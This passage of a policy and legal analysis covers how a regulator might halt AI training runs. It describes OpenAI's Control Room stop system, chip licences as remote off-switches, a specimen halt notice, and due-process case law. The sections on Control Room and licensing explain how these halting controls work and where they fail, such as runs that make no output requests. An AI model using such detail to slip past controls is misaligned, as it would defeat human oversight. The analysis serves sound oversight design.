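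Training resumed in offline environments on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had described the condition for resuming in two ways. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes it as "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." IANS reported that the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system itself to look for other gaps. A notice should use the second kind of condition, because an inspector can check whether a gap is closed but not whether a company is confident.

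OpenAI had already gone through a longer process in the summer, after an earlier security incident. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under new controls, while a significant number were still paused in mid-August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The US government did something similar with Nvidia in 2022, sending a broad letter and allowing exceptions within days. A training regulator could likewise stop a 512-chip run but let the developer continue small tests that would help settle the question.

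#### A 35-second stop

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. The company also has a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. The monitoring software sends the system the identity of the job to be stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service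 is back. OpenAI had a practical reason to build such a system. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) reports that an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop.

This design suits reinforcement learning, in which a model has to produce answers before the software can reward them. Pre-training involves no requests for answers, so Control Room, as described, would probably not halt a run like the medical one, which is mostly pre-training. The data centre would have to cancel the job in its scheduling software or cut the power. That may also take less than a minute, but someone has to know which job to cancel.

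OpenAI also operates the system itself and wanted its runs to stop. A regulator may face a developer that wants to continue, so it needs a way to stop the chips without the developer's help.

### Licences built into the chips

Petrie and colleagues propose that chips should need a current operating licence, which is a digital message signed by an authority. A second processor in their sealed chip enclosure would check for the licence and block certain work without one. A law could require such a licence only for large training runs, or require a separate signature for each run.

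The licence would expire after a set time, and the authority would stop a run by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a message ordering it to stop, but blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner.

The length of the licence determines how fast a notice takes effect. After the regulator's decision, the medical run could advance by up to 41% with weekly licences, almost 6% with daily ones and about 0.24% with hourly ones. But with hourly licences, a two-hour fault in the regulator's licensing service would stop every licensed run in the country. Daily licences seem a reasonable compromise, with a call to the data centre for emergencies.

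Petrie and colleagues suggest baseline rules that would always let a chip do small-scale work, or run particular models that authorities had approved as safe, even without a licence. A hospital that shared the medical developer's data centre could then keep using an approved model to read scans. However, it would be hard to force owners to update the baseline rules, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

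The same hardware could make a ban on use much more credible by encrypting the finished model so that it worked only on approved machines. The developer could then finish training the model without being able to send anyone a usable copy. This is still a proposal, and chips already in data centres don't have the second processor. For now, a regulator would have to rely on the data centre's staff.

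### Serving the notice and opening the review

If the developer rents its chips, the regulator should usually contact the data centre a few minutes before the developer. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which the developer could send abroad in 80 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The data centre could block large outgoing transfers and preserve its logs before the regulator telephones the developer and sends the written notice.

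The data centre operator needs to know which run is affected, which chips it uses and what to do, but not why the run was called in for review. The law should protect the operator from a claim for breach of contract if it follows the instructions. The regulator has less reason to involve the operator when the developer has cooperated and training is to continue, because news of the review could damage the developer's relationship with its supplier. If the developer owns its chips, the regulator has no one else to contact and may need to send inspectors to the site.

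#### Secret or public

Keeping a notice secret protects informants and the developer's reputation, which matters because many notices will turn out to be needless. It also keeps a customer under suspicion from learning about the inquiry. Publishing the notice warns other developers who may be dealing with the same customer and lets outsiders see how the regulator uses its power.

A company listed on a stock exchange may have to tell investors about a notice that seriously affects its business, as Nvidia did over the H20. A blanket secrecy order could force it to break either that order or securities law. Losing about $25,000 a day to idle chips would hardly matter to a large company's investors, but a small company's investors could be greatly affected if it lost its only product for several months. The law could let any developer disclose that it has received a notice and what it expects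 the notice to cost, while keeping the evidence and the customer's name confidential. The regulator could publish its own summary after the review, when less of the information is sensitive.

#### A deadline that fits the run

The notice should state when the developer must apply and when the regulator will decide. It would be better to base the decision date on how much training remains, so that the decision comes before the model is finished. A fixed period such as 30 days would be simple, but it would outlast most of the runs it applied to.

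The developer's application should explain the facts in the notice and argue that the run can safely continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls for mandatory structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For a small medical model, a few pages and the right logs would probably be enough.

There should also be a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. The Army Corps of Engineers lets a project proceed if it hasn't responded within 45 days, which puts pressure on officials to act. A training law could likewise let a run proceed if the suspicion is about paperwork, but require a new signature to extend a halt over a dangerous capability.

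### A specimen notice for the medical run

Suppose the medical developer's chips have trustworthy counters, and by the end of day 10 these have recorded the unexplained 8.5×10^22 FLOP. On day 11, inspectors repeat 1% of the run. This takes 4.1 hours, which confirms the declared utilisation of 40%, and the developer cannot explain the rest of the computation.

There is some urgency, because the extra work may be an upgrade to an existing model. It has been growing by about 8.5×10^21 FLOP a day. At that rate it would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training in

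(10^23 − 8.5×10^22) ÷ 8.5×10^21 ≈ 1.8 days.

A short hold is therefore reasonable, although nothing yet shows that the work is dangerous enough for a long halt. The notice might read as follows, under an invented law:

> To the developer of training run M-17:
>
> 1. From 18:00 today, day 11, run M-17 needs an individual licence. The class authorization for medical models no longer covers it.
> 2. The listed risk is the use of more compute than you declared.
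> 3. By the end of day 10, the counters in your 512 chips had recorded 2.6×10^23 FLOP. Your declaration implies 1.75×10^23. A timed repetition of part of the run matched your declared utilisation, and you have not explained the difference.
> 4. This notice covers M-17, any training that starts from one of its checkpoints, and all other work on these 512 chips since day 1. It does not cover your other runs.
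> 5. Save a checkpoint and stop all work on these chips by 19:00 today. Keep every log and file.
> 6. You may resume M-17 at 19:00 on day 13 unless we extend the hold. Run nothing else on these chips, give our inspectors each new checkpoint, and stop at 2.7×10^23 FLOP of declared training.
> 7. Until we decide, do not use M-17 or any model produced by the undeclared work, and do not send either to anyone else.
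> 8. Apply on the enclosed form by noon on day 13. We will decide by the end of day 17.
> 9. You may tell investors, lenders and insurers about this notice and its expected cost.
>
> Signed by the Director of Training Controls

The data centre would receive only paragraphs 4 and 5 and the date on which training may resume. If all goes to plan, events unfold like this:

| Time | What happens | Declared training completed |
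|---|---|---|
| End of day 10 | The regulator sees the reading and requests logs | 58% |
| Day 11, daytime | Inspectors carry out the timed repetition | About 60% |
| Day 11, 18:00 | The data centre blocks outgoing transfers and the developer receives the notice | About 62% |
| Day 11, 19:00, to day 13, 19:00 | Training stops while inspectors search for the second job and the developer applies | 62% |
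| Day 13, 19:00 | M-17 resumes alone, under monitoring | 62% |
| End of day 17 | The regulator decides | 87% |
| Day 20 | The run finishes, if the regulator grants a licence | 100% |

Paragraph 6 limits M-17 to 90% of its declared training because the run might speed up once it no longer shares the chips. If utilisation rose from 40% to 59%, the model would be about 98% trained by the end of day 17, and the regulator would be deciding on a practically finished model.

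During the hold, inspectors may find that the missing computation went to a harmless, undeclared experiment. The regulator could then grant the licence early and deal with the false declaration separately. If inspectors find a chemistry model being built, the regulator will have the additional evidence it needs for a longer halt.

### What the delay costs

The inspection and the hold set the medical run back by about 52 hours. At the same $2 an hour per H100, the 512 idle chips cost about $24,600 a day, so the whole delay costs about $53,000. That is roughly 13% of the $421,000 the developer would pay for the chips over the full run. At $3 an hour, the idle chips cost about $36,900 a day and the delay about $80,000. Both prices are assumptions, and actual prices depend on the provider and contract length. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but it loses about two days of use from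 equipment that is becoming outdated.

These figures leave out much of what a developer would worry about. It must still pay its engineers while they wait, and it may owe a customer compensation for late delivery. If its reservation at the data centre ended on day 18 and another company had booked the chips from then on, a two-day hold could become a wait of several weeks. Lawyers' fees for a contested application could easily exceed the rent. Patients might also wait longer for a useful model, a harm that would not appear in anybody's accounts.

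## Challenging a notice, preventing its misuse and ending it

A developer that thinks its notice is a mistake needs a quick answer. The medical run, for example, should take only 17 days. Companies that receive export notices can object in several ways, but most take weeks or years.

### Appealing against a US letter

A company can start by asking BIS to reconsider. Under BIS's *Part 756*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action may appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the bureau. The exemptions from appeal include new regulations and refusals to take a company off the Entity List, but not is-informed letters. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The company may ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse.

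The Under Secretary must decide the appeal in writing, with reasons, "within a reasonable time", and the decision is final. This remedy is weak because the Under Secretary also runs the agency that sent the letter. The letter stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. If a training regulator copied these rules, the medical developer could lose its place at the data centre long before it won its appeal.

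Going to court is harder still. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and agencies must usually invite public comment on new rules. *Administrative procedure*, section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts export control from both provisions, with two exceptions that don't cover notices. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

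The argument about legal powers will rarely succeed, as *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against US agencies, decided the case. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denied. Changji argued that Congress had authorised the list for threats such as weapons and terrorism, not for human rights abuses.

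The court replied that Changji had to show that Commerce had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" limit set by Congress, and that an ordinary mistake in reading the law was not enough. The judges found no such limit, partly because Congress also lets Commerce take any other lawful action needed to carry out the statute. They added that courts owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

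Changji also complained that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation required. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a company could use this kind of claim to enforce a regulation, and rejected the complaint anyway. The same requirement would give AI developers little protection if it appeared only in a regulation and Congress had barred ordinary court review. Lawmakers should put the requirement in the statute and let courts apply it.

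The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, may not help a company much. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, applies the decision to the Entity List and criticises BIS for widening the meaning of "national security" without clear justification. But *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, and section 4821 removes export control from the APA's rules on court review, so a company would first have to persuade a court that the decision applied to its case.

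### The Oregon wind farms

Constitutional claims are stronger, as the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) shows. The committee, known as CFIUS, is a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks.

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small firms that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. The owners were executives in the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer, and wanted to use Sany turbines. One site was inside restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training and bombing practice, even after Ralls had moved it at the Navy's urging. The other three were within seven miles of that airspace. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

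Ralls notified CFIUS of the purchase in June, after learning that the Defense Department would otherwise trigger a review. It filed 25 pages, answered questions and gave a presentation, but by its own account officials never told it their main concern. On 25 July CFIUS ordered it to stop building and stay off the sites. A stricter order on 2 August also barred Ralls from selling the firms until it had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. On 28 September President Obama ordered it to give up the wind farms within 90 days. Neither CFIUS nor the President had shown Ralls any of the evidence.

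A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that it could still examine the procedure, because Congress had not clearly ruled out constitutional claims. Ralls owned property worth about $6 million, and the Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process. The government therefore had to tell Ralls what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President acted. The earlier meetings were not enough, because Ralls could not rebut concerns that nobody had explained to it. The court required these steps even though it didn't know whether they would have changed the President's decision.

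#### What Ralls did not win

The ruling came more than 21 months after the President's order and did not cancel it. The judges let the government keep classified evidence secret and did not question the President's view that the purchase threatened national security. They left the lower court to decide whether executive privilege, which protects some confidential government discussions, covered any of the unclassified material.

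The lower court then told CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified information, consider the company's written reply and send the President an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government handed over documents.

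The D.C. Circuit also revived Ralls's case against the CFIUS order of 2 August, which had lasted only 57 days before the President replaced it. A case normally ends when the disputed order does, but the court made an exception because CFIUS orders always expire too soon for the courts to finish reviewing them, and Ralls might well face another one. A developer could make the same argument about a two-day hold on training. A win would clarify the rules for its next run but come far too late to help the current one.

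Another part of the ruling could hurt a developer during a pause. The judges contrasted Ralls's full ownership with a company's claim on Iranian assets in an older case, which it had obtained under a licence that the President could revoke at any time. A class authorization that ends when the regulator sends a notice looks more like that licence. However, the developer fully owns its code and existing checkpoints, so it might have a stronger claim against a ban on using a finished model than against an order to stop training.

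### Arguments an AI developer could add

Mark and Scher (2025) ask in *Governing AI R&D* how a US licensing scheme for AI training and release would fare in court. Scher also helped write the draft pause treaty, so the paper's advice on protecting developers comes partly from a supporter of strict limits.

A developer could challenge a notice on free speech grounds. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss, but probably not a model's parameters. If training counts as protected speech, requiring a licence restrains that speech in advance. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify a refusal. A catch-all notice would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement if the developer had to prove that its run is safe. Lawmakers could require the developer to supply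 the facts and the regulator to justify refusing a licence.

The safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule has nothing to do with what anyone expresses. A notice about undeclared computation would probably qualify. One based on a model's written answers about nerve agents is less likely to, because a court might see it as regulating content. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling interest and had drawn the rule narrowly. Mark and Scher think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons could meet this standard, but are less sure about more speculative dangers.

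A developer could also demand a hearing before it loses its permission. Georgia used to suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims, without first asking whether they were likely to be at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state had to consider likely fault before taking a licence away. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI company might be entitled to a similar hearing. They advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless renewed. A class authorization could follow this advice by granting permission for one run at a time and listing the grounds for ending it.

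A notice singles out one company, which may look unfair. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it asked others for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment because she alleged that the difference was irrational. A regulator could defend itself against such a claim by recording why it called in one medical training run and not similar ones.

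#### The case for acting first

The best argument against these protections is that they allow time for a dangerous run to finish. Mark and Scher point out that courts have let officials seize diseased food before hearing from its owner, and they expect judges to allow the same for an AI model that poses imminent danger. They also want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of the usual rulemaking process. For an important rule, that process can include 90 days of review by the White House budget office, at least 30 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. More than twelve runs like the medical one could finish, one after another, in those 210 days.

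A notice to one developer would not have to go through that process, so the comparison matters mainly for rules that apply to everyone. But even a five-day wait for a hearing would let the medical run advance by 29%. Early disclosure could also help a dishonest developer hide a checkpoint or identify an informant.

These risks justify delaying the hearing until after the stop, but not denying one altogether. Under the specimen notice, training stops for two days while the developer prepares its application. The developer could see the unclassified evidence at the start of the hold and answer it in a video call before the hold ends. Any longer halt would then depend on evidence the developer had been able to contest.

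### Remedies in the European Union

EU countries have no equivalent of section 4821, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law are violated. A company that receives a notice from a national export authority would normally challenge it in that country's courts. National law sets the deadlines and determines whether the notice stays in force during the case, so exporters in different countries could face different delays from identical notices.

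The Charter's right to good administration includes the right to be heard, access to one's file and written reasons. It applies to EU institutions, but the Court of Justice also requires national authorities to respect the right to be heard when they apply EU law. In *Sopropé* (2008), a Portuguese shoe importer had little time to respond before customs officials demanded unpaid duties. The court accepted periods of 8 to 15 days in principle, if they gave the particular importer a real chance to respond. Eight days would be almost half of the medical run, so a training regulator would need either a shorter period or a hold.

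EU courts also let an authority act before hearing the affected party when a warning would defeat the purpose. For example, a government can freeze a terrorism suspect's bank account without notice because the suspect could otherwise move the money. An authority could make a similar case for stopping a training run without warning if the developer could otherwise send its checkpoints abroad. It would still have to hear the developer afterwards.

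European law may require more disclosure than *Ralls* does when the evidence is secret. In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused entry to a French and Algerian citizen on security grounds that it would not fully explain. The Court of Justice held that he had to be told at least the essence of the grounds, even if the evidence stayed secret. The case concerned free movement within the EU, so it doesn't settle what an exporter must be told. If a court applied the same standard to the medical run, the regulator might have to reveal that it suspected a customer of making chemical weapons, but not its evidence.

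European courts can also be stricter with the company. They generally cancel a decision for breach of the right to be heard only if the outcome might have been different without the breach, a condition the American judges in *Ralls* didn't impose.

### The chip-design letters of 2025

Rights of appeal help most against an honest mistake. They are less useful if a government sends a notice for a reason it doesn't state, which may have happened with chip-design software in 2025.

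Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* describes the letters BIS sent to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, three suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence said it now needed a licence to supply certain software and technology if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user elsewhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military end use. Copies already installed in China could keep running, but the companies could not send updates or patches.

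Cadence's letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025). BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025). The requirements lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys, so both ended before the 45-day deadline for filing an appeal.

#### Were they bargaining tools?

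The timing suggests that the withdrawal of the chip design letters was linked to a deal with China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025), BIS withdrew them less than a month after China agreed to ease its limits on exports of critical minerals and the United States agreed to lift some export controls. On the day it withdrew them, BIS also released a pipeline company, Enterprise Products Partners, from a similar letter about China.

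Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the software ban as a response to China's slow approval of rare-earth exports and says it looked like a negotiating tactic. Kirkland & Ellis saw the letters as part of a broader effort to gain leverage over China, and correctly predicted that BIS might retract them if relations improved. These are outside analysts' judgements, and BIS did not answer Export Compliance Daily's questions.

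The government's stated reason could also be true, since software that designs chips for phones can design them for missiles. The argument that officials used the letters for bargaining is therefore stronger for withdrawing them than for sending them. If the military risk was unacceptable in May, BIS should have been able to explain what had changed by July. The companies' public statements don't include such an explanation.

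A government could misuse training notices in the same way. It could call several runs by a rival country's companies in for individual review, cite a risk that the models would reach a barred user, and release the runs once it had won a trade concession. A court that saw only the stated reason might find nothing wrong.

#### Letters in place of a rule

BIS can also be criticized for using the software letters to make a general rule in private. Kirkland & Ellis calls the letters a novel use of the power, because earlier ones had typically named particular customers or destinations of concern, while in these BIS treated everyone in China as a diversion risk. A published rule would have bound every supplier, but competitors that received no letter could legally keep selling similar software.

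The companies lost less than this comparison suggests, because section 4821 lets BIS issue export rules without inviting comments. A rule would still have given them a text that applied equally to their competitors and that Congress and customers could read. Letters may be a sensible way to act quickly if only a few companies supply a market, but that argument weakens each week that no rule follows.

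### A notice nobody sent

Officials can also fail by not sending a notice when they should. On 11 November 2026, US lawmakers whose committees oversee export controls and foreign relations raised this possibility in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company.

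The lawmakers state as fact that Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024. They also write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

The more serious points are allegations that the lawmakers attribute to press reports, mainly in *The New York Times*. According to these reports, the executive worked for Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The reports also suggest that officials knew of concerns about the company but "did not move to block" further supplies. None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law or that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

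Accounts of Commerce's investigation differ slightly. According to the headline of a *New York Times* article the lawmakers cite, the inquiry was "halted" after Nvidia intervened. The lawmakers write that it reportedly moved to the Justice Department and later changed, after contacts between Nvidia and Commerce officials. Both accounts could be accurate if Commerce stopped work while prosecutors continued, but neither shows whether anyone gave in to pressure.

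The Senate Banking Committee letter doesn't mention an is-informed letter. BIS could have sent Nvidia one without proving that anyone had smuggled chips, if it saw an unacceptable risk that Megaspeed would divert them to a use covered by part 744. It may have had good reasons not to, such as the risk of alerting the people under investigation or intelligence that looked weak at the time. BIS doesn't normally publish its letters, so outsiders can't be certain it never sent one.

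Appeals can't correct this kind of failure. Only people harmed by an action BIS has taken can appeal under Part 756, and a supplier that can still sell its products is unlikely to do so. Similarly, if a training regulator ignored a warning about the medical run, the developer would finish the model, and the public might never learn about the warning.

### Safeguards against both failures

Written reasons would have helped Ralls the most, because it could have answered CFIUS's concerns if it had known what they were. They would have changed little in the case of the software letters, because BIS did give a reason. A training law should therefore also require the regulator to give reasons when it withdraws a notice, including which facts have changed since it sent the notice. An official who released a run because of a trade deal would then have to admit it or lie in a signed document.

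The law should require a similar record when officials decide not to act. If an intelligence agency, an inspector or a foreign regulator recommends a notice, the regulator should have to accept or refuse in writing within two days. The refusal could stay secret, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could read it later. This seems the most useful safeguard against a case like the one alleged over Megaspeed, and it would take very little work.

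An expiry date stops a notice from staying in force just because nobody has reviewed it. The software letters had no expiry date but ended after 40 days, so adding one would not have stopped any bargaining. It would matter more for a notice like the one about Nvidia's H20 chip, which had no end date. CFIUS's own orders have a useful limit of 90 days, because it can freeze a purchase for at most 75 days and the President then has 15 days to decide. A training regulator could likewise send any halt longer than two days to a more senior official, and let it lapse if that official did nothing.

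#### Who else should look at the decision

A second official can catch mistakes, especially one with different expertise. A scientist's signature, as in the earlier example, would help if a nervous official had misread a toxicity test. It would protect less against a political decision, because both officials might answer to the same president. The reports about Megaspeed allege that people in the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department all knew of the concerns, so involving more departments would not necessarily have led to action. The second official should at least have no part in trade negotiations or in promoting the AI industry.

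An independent reviewer would be better placed to resist that pressure. Under BIS's rules, the government may show classified evidence to a judge without the company present, so the judge hears only the government's interpretation. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected. They generally can't discuss it with that person. For a training notice, an advocate could ask whether two intelligence reports came from the same informant, which the developer would have no way to know.

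This review would have to take place within a day or two, so the government would need a few judges, advocates and technical experts on call. It would work well against notices based on weak intelligence, but less well when the evidence was sound and officials acted on it only to gain leverage. The reviewer should therefore also see how the regulator had treated similar runs.

#### Turning notices into rules

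A training law could require a regulator that sends three notices on essentially the same ground within a year to publish a general rule or explain why none is needed. The software letters would have triggered this duty within about a week, since three companies received similar restrictions in that time. The regulator could issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards, which would avoid much of the 210-day delay.

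There are reasons to allow exceptions. Other developers might learn how to use a new training technique from a rule about it, and three notices about the same chemical weapons buyer don't show that the class authorization is badly drawn. In such cases the regulator could give its explanation to a legislative committee in secret.

### Ending a notice

BIS's withdrawal letter to Enterprise Products is a reasonable model for ending a notice. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS lifted the special licence requirement but reminded the company that all other export rules still applied. The company also had to keep its records, including those of shipments made while the requirement was in force. A training regulator should do the same, because logs from a cleared run may later help to explain a suspicious one.

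The withdrawal should also state that the class authorization covers the run again, and it should release any related runs that the notice included. The regulator should tell the data centre at the same time, or the developer could have permission to train but no access to the chips. If the regulator has cleared the run on the facts, the developer should not have to file a new declaration and wait again.

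The government could also compensate developers for chips left idle by a needless notice. In the example of 400 runs a year, suppose it paid each wrongly delayed developer $53,000, the medical run's idle chip rent. This would cost about $53,000 a year if the regulator waited for both independent warning signs, and more than $1 million if it acted on one. The risk to their budget would give officials a direct reason to check their evidence, but it might also make them too slow to stop a dangerous run.

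### Numbers that would reveal trouble

The European Commission publishes the number of export licences and refusals but not the number of catch-all notices. A training regulator would need to publish more than the Commission does for outsiders to judge its decisions. The measures below are examples.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notices that end in unconditional approval | The regulator acts on weak evidence | Some developers fix the problem during the review |
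| Time to a decision, compared with the training time left | Reviews outlast the runs | A halt leaves the training time unchanged |
| Share of withdrawals that cite new facts | Officials use notices for other purposes | Officials can write a plausible reason |
| Known dangerous runs that never received a notice | The regulator misses or ignores warnings | It counts only runs that someone later discovers |

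In the 400-run example, about 86% of notices would be needless if the regulator acted on one warning sign, and about 28% if it waited for both. A gap this large would show up in the approval figures. But a regulator that waited for both signs would send only about four notices a year. If each had a 28% chance of being needless, there would be a 27% chance that none of the four was, and a 31% chance that at least two were. The published share of needless notices could therefore move from 0% to 50% between years without any change in the regulator's methods, so several years' figures should be considered together.

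An approval share close to zero isn't necessarily good news either. The regulator might be choosing its cases well, but it might also be refusing licences to avoid admitting mistakes, or sending notices only when the danger is obvious and missing less obvious dangers. The number of refusals that a reviewer overturns would help separate these explanations.

Whether a decision comes soon enough depends on the length of the run. Six days is quick for a three-month run but too late for one that finishes in 41 hours. An average decision time would hide this difference, so the regulator should publish the share of decisions it made before training could have finished.

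Missed cases are the hardest to count. Suppose the regulator thoroughly audits 40 of the 400 runs at random each year, and four of the 400 are out of class. There is about a 66% chance that the audits find none of them in one year, and about a 12% chance that they find none in five such years. The regulator should therefore also count cases revealed by accidents, whistleblowers or foreign governments, and report how many had prompted an earlier recommendation to send a notice. Even one such case would deserve an investigation.

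With so few notices, a detailed table could identify a developer or warn a customer under suspicion. The regulator could publish totals once a year, after the reviews have ended, and give the individual records to a legislative committee. It should not wait longer than that, because the software letters were in force for less than six weeks.
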